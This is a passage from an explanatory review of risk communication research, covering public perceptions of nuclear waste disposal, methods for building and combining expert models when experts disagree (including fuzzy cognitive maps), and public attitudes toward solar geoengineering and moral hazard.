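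The public would consult a wider range of sources than these panels included. The Scottish Government's *Radioactive Waste Management* reports a survey of 2,158 people, in which 45% said they would get information about radioactive waste from scientists or academics, 43% from regulators and 35% from environmental organisations. More than half wanted to know more, but only 4% had ever looked anything up.

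Critics may also be worth including on an expert panel even when most specialists think they are wrong. *The emergence of mistrustful civic vigilance*, a comparison of nuclear policy in Finland, France, Germany and Spain, discusses earlier research suggesting that distrustful citizens can make decisions more robust, for instance by developing their own expertise to check official expertise. A panel that includes such critics will agree on fewer arrows in the influence diagram, and its organisers will need a formal way to combine the panel's views.

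### Does knowing more settle the argument?

Some spacecraft carry nuclear power sources, and a failed launch or an uncontrolled return to Earth could scatter radioactive material. In his Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Public perceptions of the risks of an unfamiliar technology*, Michael Maharik used this little-known hazard to extend the mental-models method to unfamiliar technologies. His expert baseline was a model of the physical processes that could create a risk.

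Maharik and Fischhoff (1992), in *The Risks of Using Nuclear Energy Sources in Space*, used open and more directed questions to compare the beliefs of 30 lay activists with an expert model of this kind. The activists' beliefs were accurate in some respects and weak in others, so even people who campaign on such issues can have misconceptions worth correcting.

*Risk Knowledge and Risk Attitudes Regarding Nuclear Energy Sources in Space* (Maharik and Fischhoff, 1993) reports four studies in which people who knew more about the risks viewed the technology more favourably. The exceptions were two groups recruited from strongly pro-industry or pro-environment organisations. Maharik and Fischhoff conclude that a technology will get a more favourable hearing if its message gets out, provided it has "a legitimate story to tell" and opinion is not already too polarised.

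It is unclear whether the knowledge or the approval came first, as with the similar pattern in the nanotechnology surveys. A trial would be better evidence, and Maharik ran one comparing his own communication with material from NASA. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, the review by Boase and colleagues, reports no significant difference in how much the two influenced attitudes. But both groups read about the subject, so the trial can't show whether information changed more minds than reading nothing would have. Maharik's communication was also more than 50 pages long, and participants did not have to read all of it.

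The content of the baseline limits what any such test can show. An activist might know how a generator could break up in the atmosphere and still think that the mission isn't worth the risk, or that NASA would play down an accident. She would get full marks on a test of physical processes, but the test wouldn't cover her reasons for objecting. Many more people already have a firm opinion on nuclear waste, so the two exceptions may be a better guide than the general trend.

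### What Nevadans objected to

In 1987 the United States Congress made Yucca Mountain the only candidate for a national repository, managed by the Department of Energy. Many officials and engineers blamed the resulting opposition on ignorance. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, argued that it came from dread and a collapse of trust, and that better information about the engineering would do little to change it.

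In surveys, 3,334 people gave the first thoughts that came to mind about an underground nuclear waste repository. Of the 10,000 replies, 539 were "dangerous" and 306 were "death", while only 37 were "safe". Hardly anyone mentioned electricity. In Nevada, more than 90% of people whose first thought was very negative said they would vote against the repository.

In a 1989 national survey, 68% of respondents disagreed that the Department of Energy would promptly and fully disclose accidents at its waste facilities. Nevadans who expected the department to mishandle more waste had some basis in its record. It ran the country's nuclear weapons plants, where decades of leaks had left a clean-up bill that officials expected to exceed $150 billion.

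People also thought the plan was unfair. Nationally, 76% said that a state that produces no high-level waste should not have to take everyone else's, and a majority judged a single national repository the least fair of five options. Nearly three-quarters of Nevadans wanted their state to keep fighting even if it lost federal benefits. A more accurate understanding of how canisters corrode would not address these objections.

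However, respondents both distrusted the department and saw the waste as hazardous, so the surveys do not show that trust mattered more. About 72% nationally expected road and rail accidents on the way to the site. Some may have expected accidents because they distrusted the department, while the reverse may have been true for others.

Other evidence suggests that people accept radiation for reasons other than understanding it. Slovic (2012) points out in *The perception gap* that the public worries much less about medical X-rays and radon than about nuclear waste, and that most radiation experts see more risk than the public does in X-rays and radon and less in nuclear waste. He attributes the difference partly to trust. The EAGLE interviewees accepted nuclear medicine mostly because they trusted doctors, and few could have explained how it worked. Patients also benefit directly from a scan,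 so trust can't be the whole explanation.

Slovic and colleagues expected the distrust to last. They wrote that if a bookkeeper embezzles once, a hundred honest actions afterwards will do little to restore your confidence. The National Research Council had advised the Department of Energy to stop promising to get everything right the first time and to admit what it did not know. Slovic and colleagues suspected that this candour might reduce trust further, but gave no evidence. They recommended postponing the repository and keeping the waste where it was, in dry casks that the regulator considered safe for at least 100 years. The United States still has no permanent repository for its spent fuel.

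### Two Saturdays in Manchester and Swindon

A British exercise in 2016 shows what people ask when they have time to learn about nuclear waste. *Public dialogue on geological disposal and working with communities* (2016) describes how the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) invited 54 people to two Saturdays of discussion. DECC chose places with no nuclear site nearby and wanted few participants with strong views. Specialists from the department and from Radioactive Waste Management, the government-owned body responsible for delivering the repository, answered participants' questions.

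Participants asked about the waste itself, but they also often asked how the site would be chosen, what the local effects would be, who would monitor it in future, what other countries had done and how it fitted into energy policy. A baseline that covered only the hazard would help answer the questions about the waste and its effects, but few others.

By the end the participants knew visibly more, but their trust in "the Government" to make the right decisions about nuclear waste had not risen markedly. Many said they would have answered more favourably if the question had named DECC, whose staff they had met. Meeting officials may build trust that a leaflet cannot, but DECC was paying for the event, and politeness may have influenced what the participants said.

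One discussion concerned a community's right to withdraw after talks had begun. The specialists explained that Radioactive Waste Management would pull out anyway if the rock proved unsuitable or the risk unacceptable. The discussion suggested that a community was more likely to want to leave because evidence conflicted or trust had broken down. The right therefore matters most when experts disagree and cannot tell residents who is correct.

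The participants wanted local people to have time to learn before voting, so that nobody simply reacted to the word "nuclear", and most favoured a consultation followed by a referendum. But information and lengthy discussion don't guarantee consent. West Cumbria spent three years on a local engagement process. According to Landström and Kemp's *The Power of Place*, the process changed both the science and the public, but in 2013 the county council voted against going any further.

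### Can trust go into the diagram?

Someone who uses the mental-models method can reply that the expert baseline need not be limited to physics. The radon diagram included a fan because householders could install one. A repository diagram could include the quality of inspection, with an arrow to the chance that workers find a leak in time. If an interviewee then said that managers would cut corners and hide the results, the coder could match her answer to the diagram, whereas under a purely physical baseline it would lower her accuracy score. Fischhoff has also addressed trust, saying at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022) that creating and keeping it requires continuing two-way communication.

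German researchers have included trust in a model, and the results partly support both sides. *The role of trust and risk perception* (2022) reports an online survey of about 5,000 people that measured acceptance of the site-selection procedure, a possible siting decision, and the repository itself. Trust mainly helped explain acceptance of the procedure. In *Procedural fairness and safety in the acceptance of nuclear waste disposal*, Seidl and Drögemüller (2024) surveyed 2,490 people and found that those who thought the procedure was fair were more likely to accept it, and those who believed a repository could be safe were more likely to accept the repository.

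So beliefs about safety matter, and comparing them with an expert account is worthwhile. But these are correlations, and Germany had not chosen a site, so most people were judging a repository that would never be near them. Trust was also more common than it had been in Nevada. *Current research findings on the search for a repository* (2024), published by Germany's nuclear waste regulator, BASE, reports a survey in which a majority said they trusted BASE and the other organisations involved. About two-thirds thought public participation was essential.

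An arrow from trust to acceptance, however, doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. Participants in the trial of the British online tool all criticised the version without logos. Adding a logo could make them trust the tool more without making the repository any safer.

The arrow also takes a side in an argument about what distrust means. *Trust, justice, and expertise in nuclear waste management* (2024) used Q-methodology, in which people sort statements by how far they agree with them and a statistical analysis finds shared patterns. Among a varied group of British stakeholders it identified three views:

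- "Managing a distrustful public"
- "Fair and democratic nuclear waste decision-making"
- "Putting the experts in control"

Burial had support across the stakeholders, but they disagreed about the future of nuclear power and how much say communities should have. A diagram that includes trust is useful to someone who wants to manage a distrustful public, but someone who wants a fair decision may object that residents are entitled to refuse, whatever the diagram predicts. The paper recommends stronger rights of withdrawal for communities, which a leaflet cannot provide. An earlier study, *Industry and stakeholder perspectives on the social and ethical aspects*, found that stakeholders disagreed even about whom to trust for scientific information about the risks, so they might also have rejected one another's choice of experts.

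### Benefits that few people mentioned

A diagram of how a repository might fail also leaves out the reason for building one. *Positive aspects of high-level waste disposal* (2025) reports what 2,490 Germans said in 2022 about the benefits of a deep repository. Most wrote nothing positive or said there were no benefits. Some said it would solve the waste problem, but few mentioned jobs or compensation, which researchers often list as benefits. People who saw high risks named fewer benefits. Yet a majority preferred a repository to keeping the waste in surface storage.

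Some people may have left the box blank because they were in a hurry. But the benefit of a repository is that the waste no longer sits somewhere worse, and that is easy to miss when the question mentions only the repository. American answers also seem to vary with the question. In the 1989 surveys, the typical respondent wanted to live at least 200 miles from a repository, twice as far as from a chemical-waste landfill. In a more recent poll for Deep Isolation, a company that sells disposal technology, over 80% said that finding a permanent solution should be a national priority (World Nuclear News, *US poll finds support for deep geologic disposal*).

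If the baseline covered only the hazards of burial, an interviewee could name every route by which a canister might leak and score 100% for completeness without mentioning the waste already in surface stores. Researchers could fix this by adding those stores to the diagram, along with the people who must guard and maintain them for as long as the waste stays there. *Positive aspects of high-level waste disposal* proposes a similar comparison for public discussion. The choice of comparison would affect the result, as it did in Pittsburgh. Describing neglected surface stores would make burial look attractive, so a fair account would also have to explain why Slovic and colleagues preferred to leave the waste in dry casks for the time being.

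## How can an expert baseline be built when experts disagree?

A panel on nuclear waste that includes critics of burial will agree on fewer arrows in an influence diagram than a panel of supporters, so the researchers have to decide which arrows to draw. They can keep only the arrows everyone accepts, include every arrow that anyone defends, or draw a separate diagram for each side. They can also ask the experts for numerical estimates and combine them. The right choice depends on what the experts disagree about.

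### Amounts, causes and values

Experts who disagree only about the size of a risk can use the same influence diagram, since its arrows have no numbers. The size still matters if a leaflet has to tell householders the radon level at which to act.

Vague words can hide this kind of disagreement. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a 2014 slide deck, Granger Morgan reports that senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to words proposed for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that one adviser would call "likely" was about 10,000 times the lowest that another would. Experts who all call a harm "likely" may therefore disagree widely about how probable it is.

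Experts who disagree about causes will draw different diagrams. Burgman, Layman and French, in *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021), describe an exercise in which 13 research groups received the same data on fallout from Chernobyl. The data covered air, soil, water and local diets, and each group had to estimate how much radioactive caesium had built up in people's bodies. The groups built different models. One assumed that farmers would till the soil, which would have left less caesium for crops to absorb, and most of its estimates for 1989 were too low.

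Experts can also agree on every arrow and number in the expert model and still disagree about what to do. One may think it wrong to leave dangerous waste to future generations, who cannot consent to it, while another thinks today's residents should come first. A layperson who sides with either has not made a factual mistake, so there is nothing for a mental-models study to correct.

Researchers can often tell these cases apart by asking each expert what would change their mind. A geologist who would accept a repository if leaks proved ten times rarer than she expects disagrees about an amount. If she would object however rare they were, she is probably objecting because of her values. Morgan also recommends bringing a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can mention any published result that conflicts with an expert's answer. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the result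 and changes the answer. More often, he has found, the expert knows the result but disagrees with it, because they distrust how the group that published it calibrated its instruments.

### One interviewee, four sets of scores

Suppose experts A and B each draw ten arrows for some new technology, and six of the arrows are the same. Together they have drawn 14. An interviewee names five, of which three appear in both diagrams and two only in B's. Her scores depend on the baseline:

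| Baseline | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows both experts drew (6) | 3/6 = 50% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Arrows either expert drew (14) | 5/14 = 36% | 5/5 = 100% |
| A's diagram (10) | 3/10 = 30% | 3/5 = 60% |
| B's diagram (10) | 5/10 = 50% | 5/5 = 100% |

Two of her five beliefs are wrong according to A's diagram, but none are wrong according to B's. If the researchers interviewed only A, they might write a leaflet to correct two beliefs that B would defend.

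Keeping only the shared arrows gives the communicators material they can state without taking sides. But unless the coders mark disputed beliefs separately, they will count her two extra beliefs as errors, just as they would under A's diagram. The shared set also shrinks as the panel grows. If each of ten experts has a 90% chance of mentioning a particular arrow, independently of the others, the chance that all ten mention it is only 35%. The remaining arrows may not be very useful, because the disputed ones are often why people are arguing about the technology.

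Even when experts agree on a diagram, it may be incomplete. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, British modellers advised the government to shield vulnerable people, but their models left out agency staff who worked in several care homes and could carry the virus from one to another. One of the modellers later said that plenty of academics and policy-makers could probably have pointed this out if the modellers had asked. Burgman and colleagues use the case to argue for consulting a wider range of people, including some without the usual credentials.

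Including all 14 arrows avoids marking any expert's view as wrong, but it produces a diagram that neither expert believes. A layperson who agreed with B about everything would score only 10/14 (71%) for completeness. The problem gets worse with a large panel, where one eccentric member can add any number of arrows.

Some researchers compromise by keeping the arrows that appear most often in experts' diagrams. Burgman and colleagues describe a workshop on what drives fires in Australian forests, where groups with different backgrounds drew their own diagrams. One group built its diagram around moisture and another around microclimate. The organisers combined 13 diagrams into one by keeping mainly the most common factors and arrows, but they concluded that a main benefit of the exercise was the chance to compare the separate diagrams.

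If researchers keep a separate diagram for each camp of experts, each diagram remains something a real expert could believe, and the researchers can see which lay "errors" depend on whose diagram they use. However, this requires more coding and some awkward decisions about how many camps there are. It also gives a camp of two people the same prominence as a camp of two hundred. Researchers can report how many specialists hold each view, but readers may still think the field is evenly split.

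For a leaflet, the most useful approach is probably to sort lay beliefs by whether all, some or none of the experts accept them. The interviewee would then have three accepted beliefs, two disputed ones and no errors. She also missed three of the six shared arrows, which the leaflet could explain without controversy. If the disputed arrows affect anything she has to decide, the leaflet could say that experts disagree about them.

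Before coding anything, the researchers should show A the four arrows that only B drew, because A may reject them or may not have thought of them. If A accepts the two that the interviewee named, the number of shared arrows rises from six to eight. The interviewee's completeness on them is then 5/8, or 63%, and those two arrows no longer count as errors.

### Should researchers average the experts' numbers?

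When experts disagree about an amount, researchers can ask each of them for a range or a probability and combine the answers. Structured procedures of this kind are called expert elicitation. Morgan and David Keith, who later worked together on the first CCS interviews, used one for *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995). They interviewed 16 American climate scientists individually and asked, among other things, how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Fifteen gave ranges that broadly overlapped, while the other was confident the warming would be well below 1°C.

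The low estimate implied a different view of how the climate works. Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the world by slightly more than 1°C, and changes in water vapour, clouds and ice add to that warming or reduce it. Someone who expects well under 1°C must think these changes mostly reduce the warming, while someone who expects 2 or 3°C must think they add to it.

Averaging the estimates would hide this disagreement. In round numbers, if fifteen experts say 2.5°C and one says 0.3°C, the average is 2.4°C, and a reader could not tell from it that one expert disagreed with the rest about whether the climate amplifies warming. Later evidence has gone heavily against the low estimate, but an average calculated in 1995 would have hidden the dispute from policymakers whichever side the evidence later supported.

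Keith argued in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996) that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If fifteen out of sixteen experts agree, that is 94% of them, but the fifteen may have trained in the same departments and relied on the same computer models, and so provide much less than fifteen independent pieces of evidence. A 2009 guide to scientific uncertainty from the CCSP, the American government's climate research programme, repeated the argument. Morgan was its lead author and Keith was a co-author. The guide points out that one expert with an unusual view may be right and all the others wrong. It favours working through what each expert's view implies, so that decision-makers can see whether the disagreement matters.

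Morgan adds in his slides that a combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment if the experts hold very different models. He is firmest about non-linear models, saying one should "definitely not" feed combined judgments into them. In an invented example, deaths from a pollutant equal people's exposure multiplied by the deaths per unit of exposure. Expert A thinks the exposure is 4 units and each unit causes 1 death. Expert B thinks the exposure is 1 unit, which causes 4 deaths. Both expect 4 deaths. If researchers pool the two views on each factor separately and treat each view as equally likely, the model will sometimes multiply 4 by 4 and get 16, and sometimes multiply 1 by 1 and get 1. The average across all four combinations is 6.25 deaths, which is more than either expert expects.

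In that example, running the model once for each expert would have shown that their disagreement did not affect the number of deaths. The CCSP guide recommends separate runs wherever there are distinct schools of thought. Where experts' ranges overlap a good deal, it says the method of combining them makes little difference, so averaging does little harm.

Not everyone accepts this advice. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (2010) reports no consensus on when to combine experts' judgments, though it favours reporting them separately when their values differ widely. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) recommends pooling the judgments and finding out why they differ. A health service deciding whether to buy a drug needs an answer, and an official who receives sixteen separate ranges will probably average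 them in her head, less carefully than a statistician would. This is a good reason to combine numbers that feed directly into a decision. It is a weaker reason to combine judgments in a mental-models baseline, because researchers use the baseline to compare beliefs and don't need a single number from it.

Some organisers try to get the experts to agree instead. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* (2024) describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer individually, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. In the Sheffield method, experts discuss their reasons as a group and try to reach a consensus. The CCSP guide warns that groups often converge because people avoid conflict or one or two members dominate, and that they become overconfident as they converge. It suggests letting experts discuss the evidence together and then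 judge alone.

### Weighting experts by how well they do on a test

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way of combining experts' judgements that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. He and Abigail Colson explained it to policymakers in *Expert Elicitation* (2018). The organisers ask the experts questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range, judging that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the range and a 5% chance of being above it. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about nine out of ten true answers will fall within the range.

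The expert gets one score for how closely the results fit that pattern and another for giving narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true value with a wide enough range. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight, but an expert whose first score is too low gets no weight. The organisers then use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions of interest.

Cooke's method is attractive because an expert's influence depends on a test instead of a reputation. Specialists still argue about how much better the results are than a plain average, and the CCSP guide says that simple weighted averages usually do as well as more sophisticated methods. The method also needs test questions that resemble the real one. These are easy to write for earthquakes or disease, which have long records, but hard to write for a technology that nobody has used.

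A good score on a test of numerical estimates doesn't show that an expert has the causes right either. In the Chernobyl exercise, the group that was wrong about tilling still got the highest caesium levels of 1989 about right, because it had also overestimated how much people differed from one another and the two errors cancelled out.

When experts disagree about causes, researchers can ask them about the rival explanations directly. Morgan describes work by John Evans and colleagues on whether low doses of formaldehyde cause cancer. They built trees of alternative biological processes, and health experts judged how likely each alternative was to be correct. This method produces probabilities while keeping the explanations separate. But someone has to list the plausible explanations first, and experts have to be willing to give a fair probability to a rival theory they think is nonsense.

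### Taking the arrows from the literature

Specialists in solar geoengineering disagree even about whether anyone should study it, so researchers could try another approach there. In *Eliciting Mental Models for Understanding Reasoning for and Against Solar Geoengineering Research*, Rothman, Aminpour and colleagues (2023) considered research on putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. They took the causal links from published work and asked each expert what effect each link had.

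The researchers found 256 relevant publications and analysed the 59 that dealt most closely with the arguments for and against research. From these they drew 22 concepts and 61 relationships, such as one from small field tests to public concern about climate change. The relationships had a direction but no sign or strength. Ten experts then completed a questionnaire, rating how an increase in one concept would affect another on a seven-point scale from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase". They could also answer "no effect" or "I don't know", and could add concepts and relationships.

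Experts who disagree about causes can use the same set of arrows, because anyone who rejects an arrow can answer "no effect". Their answers also reveal disagreements that don't appear in an influence diagram whose arrows aren't marked positive or negative. In such a diagram, two experts may draw the same arrow from research to emissions cuts, even though one thinks research would discourage cuts and the other thinks it would alarm people into making more of them.

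The drawback of this method is that it prompts the experts. Burgman and colleagues report that people who have to consider every possible pair of factors produce much larger diagrams than people who draw freely. The solar geoengineering experts considered only relationships found in the literature, but some may still have rated arrows they would never have mentioned unprompted. A layperson answering open questions would look ignorant compared with a diagram made this way, partly because she had no list of relationships to consider.

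### Running a map as a simulation

Rothman and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a diagram in which every arrow has a weight between −1 and +1, and which a computer can run to see what follows when one factor changes. The software guide *FCMpy* (2021) gives the most basic rule for updating the factors:

Aᵢ(t+1) = f( Σⱼ Aⱼ(t) × wⱼᵢ )

To find the new value of factor i, the computer multiplies the current value of every factor j by the weight of its arrow to i and adds up the results. The function f then keeps the total within a fixed range. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose range is −1 to +1. The computer repeats the calculation until no value changes by more than a tiny amount.

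An invented map has three factors: research, emissions cuts and harm to society. An opponent of research believes that it strongly discourages emissions cuts (−0.7), that it slightly reduces harm by improving decisions (−0.2), and that emissions cuts reduce harm (−0.6). Research stays at 1, representing a large increase, and the other two factors start at 0, meaning no change.

- **Round 1:** cuts = tanh(−0.7) = −0.60, and harm = tanh(−0.2) = −0.20.
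- **Round 2:** cuts stay at −0.60, and harm = tanh(−0.2 + (−0.60 × −0.6)) = tanh(0.16) = +0.16.
- **Round 3:** nothing changes, so the run stops.

Harm falls at first because the loss of emissions cuts takes a round to have an effect. Harm ends up above zero, so on this map research does more harm than good.

A supporter can use the same arrows with different weights and get the opposite result. The table also includes a map made by averaging the two experts' weights, and a second common update rule, given in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Interpretable Image Classification* (2024), that adds a factor's own previous value to the total before applying f.

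| Map | Research → cuts | Research → harm | Cuts → harm | Final harm, basic rule | Final harm, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.41 | −0.66 |
| Opponent | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.16 | +0.83 |
| Average of the two | −0.4 | −0.35 | −0.6 | −0.12 | +0.69 |

Under the basic rule, the averaged map suggests that research slightly reduces harm, which neither expert believes. Under the second rule, it suggests that research increases harm considerably. Each expert's own map gives the same direction of effect under both rules, but the direction in the averaged map depends on which rule is set in the software. Some researchers merge maps by adding up the weights arrow by arrow, as Burgman and colleagues describe, and they should at least check whether a different rule changes the result.

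The final values are not probabilities or numbers of deaths. A harm of 0.83 is not five times as bad as a harm of 0.16, since the same beliefs produced both. Some larger maps with loops also never settle, and instead repeat a cycle or change chaotically, as *Classification and Feature Transformation with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021) notes.

### What the ten experts' maps can show

Seven of the ten experts supported laboratory research and three opposed it. In this study, laboratory research meant computer simulations, social science and contained chemistry experiments. Only four experts supported small field tests and six opposed them, even though the researchers defined these tests as having a trivial effect on the environment. Three people therefore supported laboratory work but not field tests, a difference that a survey question about "research" in general would not have shown.

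When Rothman and colleagues ran the maps with more laboratory research, the overall risk to society fell for all seven supporters and rose for all three opponents. The results for field tests also matched every expert's stated position. These matches are weak evidence that the maps captured how the experts reasoned, because the procedure nearly guaranteed them. Before the final runs, the researchers showed each expert their map in an interview and discussed any inconsistencies with what the expert had said about the overall effects of research. The experts could then change whatever they liked.

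The number of maps that matched before the interviews would be more informative, but the working paper does not report it or give the update rule. Rothman and colleagues describe the paper as a work in progress, so a later version may include both. Revising the maps was a sensible way to help experts set out their views, since a first attempt at rating 61 arrows will contain slips. But Doyle and colleagues list the researcher's influence among the main difficulties of drawing out mental models, and that influence is hard to avoid when the researcher has just pointed out a contradiction.

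The interviews were probably more useful than the simulations. Most supporters and most opponents agreed that deploying solar geoengineering without research would increase the overall risk, mainly because of the political consequences. A few opponents thought field tests were necessary but wanted international governance and funding first. One supporter objected that a safe and effective technology might never be used if everyone waited for democratic governance. Two opponents would accept modest laboratory research but not large investments, which they thought would distract from more urgent climate work.

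These answers are more useful to a communicator than the seven-to-three split, which is weak evidence of what specialists in general think. The researchers started from a pool of just over 250 scholars, chosen to include opponents who had signed a call for an international agreement not to use the technology, and they warn against generalising from the ten who took part. Morgan would not regard an unrepresentative sample as a fault in itself, because experts are chosen for an elicitation to cover the range of serious views. But nobody should use the proportions in such a sample as weights.

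Many of the 61 relationships are about politics, such as whether research would create a lobby for deployment or whether public participation would lead to more careful decisions. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. An atmospheric chemist may be no better than a well-informed layperson at predicting what governments will do. For relationships like these, the researchers may not have an expert baseline, however carefully they combine the experts' answers. A layperson who disagrees with those answers has not necessarily made an error.

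The maps also leave little room for values. Rothman and colleagues assumed that anyone who supported research believed it would benefit society overall, and that anyone who opposed it believed the reverse. Yet one supporter compared restricting laboratory research to restricting free speech. Someone could hold that view while expecting the research to do slightly more harm than good, and a map that predicts harm cannot record it. If an interviewer treats the mismatch between the map and the expert's support as an inconsistency, the expert may change some weights to remove it, and the map will then present a disagreement about rights as one about causes.

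## Does hearing about solar geoengineering weaken support for cutting emissions?

In most experiments, ordinary people who read a balanced description of solar geoengineering supported emissions cuts about as much as people who had not read it, or slightly more. Support can fall if people are told that the technology will solve most of the problem. Many scientists had feared that support would fall more generally, and two experts in Rothman and colleagues' study had a similar worry about large research programmes.

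Surveys also showed that most Americans know little or nothing about solar geoengineering, but a sizeable minority think their government is already doing it. Researchers had not encountered this with carbon storage or nanotechnology.

### What Americans had heard by 2024

Buck, Shah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,076 Americans in September 2024 for *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States*. Solar geoengineering was new to 57.5% of them, and only 3.6% said they were very familiar with it. After reading a short description, 32.6% supported more research and 43.7% opposed it. Half of Democrats were in favour, compared with 19% of Republicans.

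Earlier surveys had found much more support for research, at 72% in a 2011 paper, 81% in one from 2019 and 50% in one from 2023. Buck and colleagues warn against concluding that support has simply fallen, and suspect that their description influenced the answers. It mentioned possible harm to the ozone layer, the environment, farming and rainfall, whereas the 2019 description mentioned no risks. But the 2023 survey used almost the same text as Buck and colleagues and still found 50% support, so the wording can't explain the whole difference.

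The order of the questions may have contributed. Before the questions about solar geoengineering, respondents had to say whether climate policies were "part of an elite plan" for more government control, and whether these policies were part of a plot called the "Great Reset". This could have made some people suspicious. More than a third of the respondents also came from five regions that the researchers deliberately oversampled, so the percentages are not exact national figures.

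### People who think it has already begun

One in five respondents (20.6%) said it was somewhat or completely true that the government was using aeroplanes to put chemicals into the air to counteract global warming. Another 49.6% were unsure, and 30% thought it was false. No such programme exists, and scientists study solar geoengineering mainly with computer models. The belief resembles the older "chemtrails" theory that aircraft secretly spray harmful chemicals, which about 20% believed.

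Some of these answers were probably pseudo-opinions. When first asked what came to mind about solar geoengineering, only 1.3% of respondents mentioned chemtrails or anything similar. Before answering the true-or-false questions, respondents read that scientists had proposed releasing gases from high-altitude aircraft, which may have made a secret programme sound more plausible. But some people clearly had the idea already, since participants raised it themselves in three of the project's ten focus groups.

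The project also included 64 interviews that covered solar geoengineering. The interviewees were local professionals, such as officials, energy specialists and people who ran charities, rather than the lay people a mental-models study needs, but the interviews show how detailed the belief can be. One Californian said that samples of snow and water had contained aluminium and barium, blamed jet fuel, and thought the resulting layer in the sky was the real cause of warming. The same person had noticed fewer birds and bees. In a West Virginia focus group, a participant went from talking about the spraying of chemicals to talking about recycling that ends up in landfill.

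Buck and colleagues call such beliefs "para-environmentalism". The beliefs lack evidence and circulate outside environmental organisations, but grow out of common environmental worries about industrial chemicals and poorly regulated companies. This is a plausible reading of the conversations, but the survey supports it less clearly, because people who saw themselves as environmentally concerned were no more or less likely than others to believe in the spraying. Belief was more common among conservatives, religious people, women and the young.

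Interviewers should ask people what they have heard and believe about solar geoengineering before briefing them. A text that opens with aircraft and reflective particles would seem to confirm what the Californian already thought.

Studies also need to ask whether people think solar geoengineering is already happening, because that belief affects how their other answers should be interpreted. Someone who opposes "research" may be trying to stop a spraying programme that she believes is already under way.

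Researchers making an ordinary comparison with an expert baseline would count her belief as an error and recommend a leaflet to correct it. Buck and colleagues expect that people who already suspect the authorities of manipulating them would see such a leaflet as more manipulation. They recommend giving people accurate information before false beliefs take hold, together with conversations in which experts answer questions about pollution and power as well as the technology. They did not test either recommendation.

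### Hope and suspicion in 22 countries

Most surveys of opinion on solar geoengineering have taken place in rich countries. A larger project, which Buck and colleagues draw on, held 44 focus groups with 323 participants in 22 countries, one urban and one rural group in each country. Participants received information a week in advance, and the organisers excluded people who firmly denied climate change.

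Groups in poorer countries were more hopeful about the technology but raised a wider range of concerns. They hoped it would relieve extreme heat and protect food supplies, and feared uneven cooling would damage harvests. Participants in China and India briefly discussed whether it might give their countries more room to industrialise. Most groups in rich countries compared the technology to science fiction, but only three groups elsewhere did. Groups in the rich and the poorest countries often expected powerful states to adjust the climate to suit themselves, but nobody in the Chinese or Indian groups mentioned this.

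Many groups supported small outdoor tests because they thought the tests would reveal widespread side effects. Scientists could learn about the physics of the particles or the equipment from a small test, but they would have to cool the whole planet for years to observe the effects on different regions. The information that participants received had not explained this. Mental-models studies are good at finding this sort of misunderstanding, and correcting it could change whether people want the tests.

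Attitudes also differ among rich countries. *Social attitudes towards climate interventions*, by Sovacool, Fritz and colleagues, compares surveys of about 1,000 people in each of five European countries and describes Austrians as particularly sceptical.

Many groups in both rich and poor countries worried that solar geoengineering would let people keep burning fossil fuels. Specialists call this objection moral hazard.

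### Who would relax, and compared with what?

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. A homeowner with fire insurance may take less care to prevent fires, because the insurer will bear most of the loss. David Keith applied the term to solar geoengineering in 2000. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes a version by a scholar named Lin, in which research is the insurance policy, the government is the insurer and the public is insured. The comparison is loose, since no insurer would compensate the public if the technology failed.

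The worry is that knowing about solar geoengineering will lead people to do less to cut emissions than they otherwise would. A traveller who feels safer might stop paying to offset her flights, and a voter might turn against a carbon tax. A government might set a weaker target because it expects to cool the planet later. An oil company might use the prospect to argue for delay without believing that the technology would ever work. Gernot Wagner, in *Geoengineering*, prefers the terms "mitigation deterrence" and, for outright cases, "mitigation obstruction".

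If solar geoengineering safely reduced the damage from warming, people might reasonably cut emissions a little more slowly. But it would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and stopping it suddenly could cause rapid, extreme warming, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). The fear is that people would slow those cuts more than the technology justified.

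Other researchers predicted that hearing about solar geoengineering would strengthen support for cutting emissions. People who learn that scientists are seriously considering dimming sunlight might conclude that climate change is worse than they had thought. They might also dislike the technology so much that they would support cutting emissions to avoid needing it.

### Paying for offsets and voting on a tax

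Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz tested these predictions with real money in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2015; journal article 2016). They gave Germans in an online panel €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, at €1 for every 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Beforehand, everyone read about climate change. One group also read about putting particles into the stratosphere, and another read a longer text about climate change, to separate the effect of the subject from that of extra reading.

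People who read only the basic text bought 4.00 offsets on average, those who read the longer climate text bought 4.22, and those who read about solar geoengineering bought 4.59. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for people's other answers, the researchers estimated that reading about solar geoengineering increased purchases by about 0.8 offsets, a statistically significant increase.

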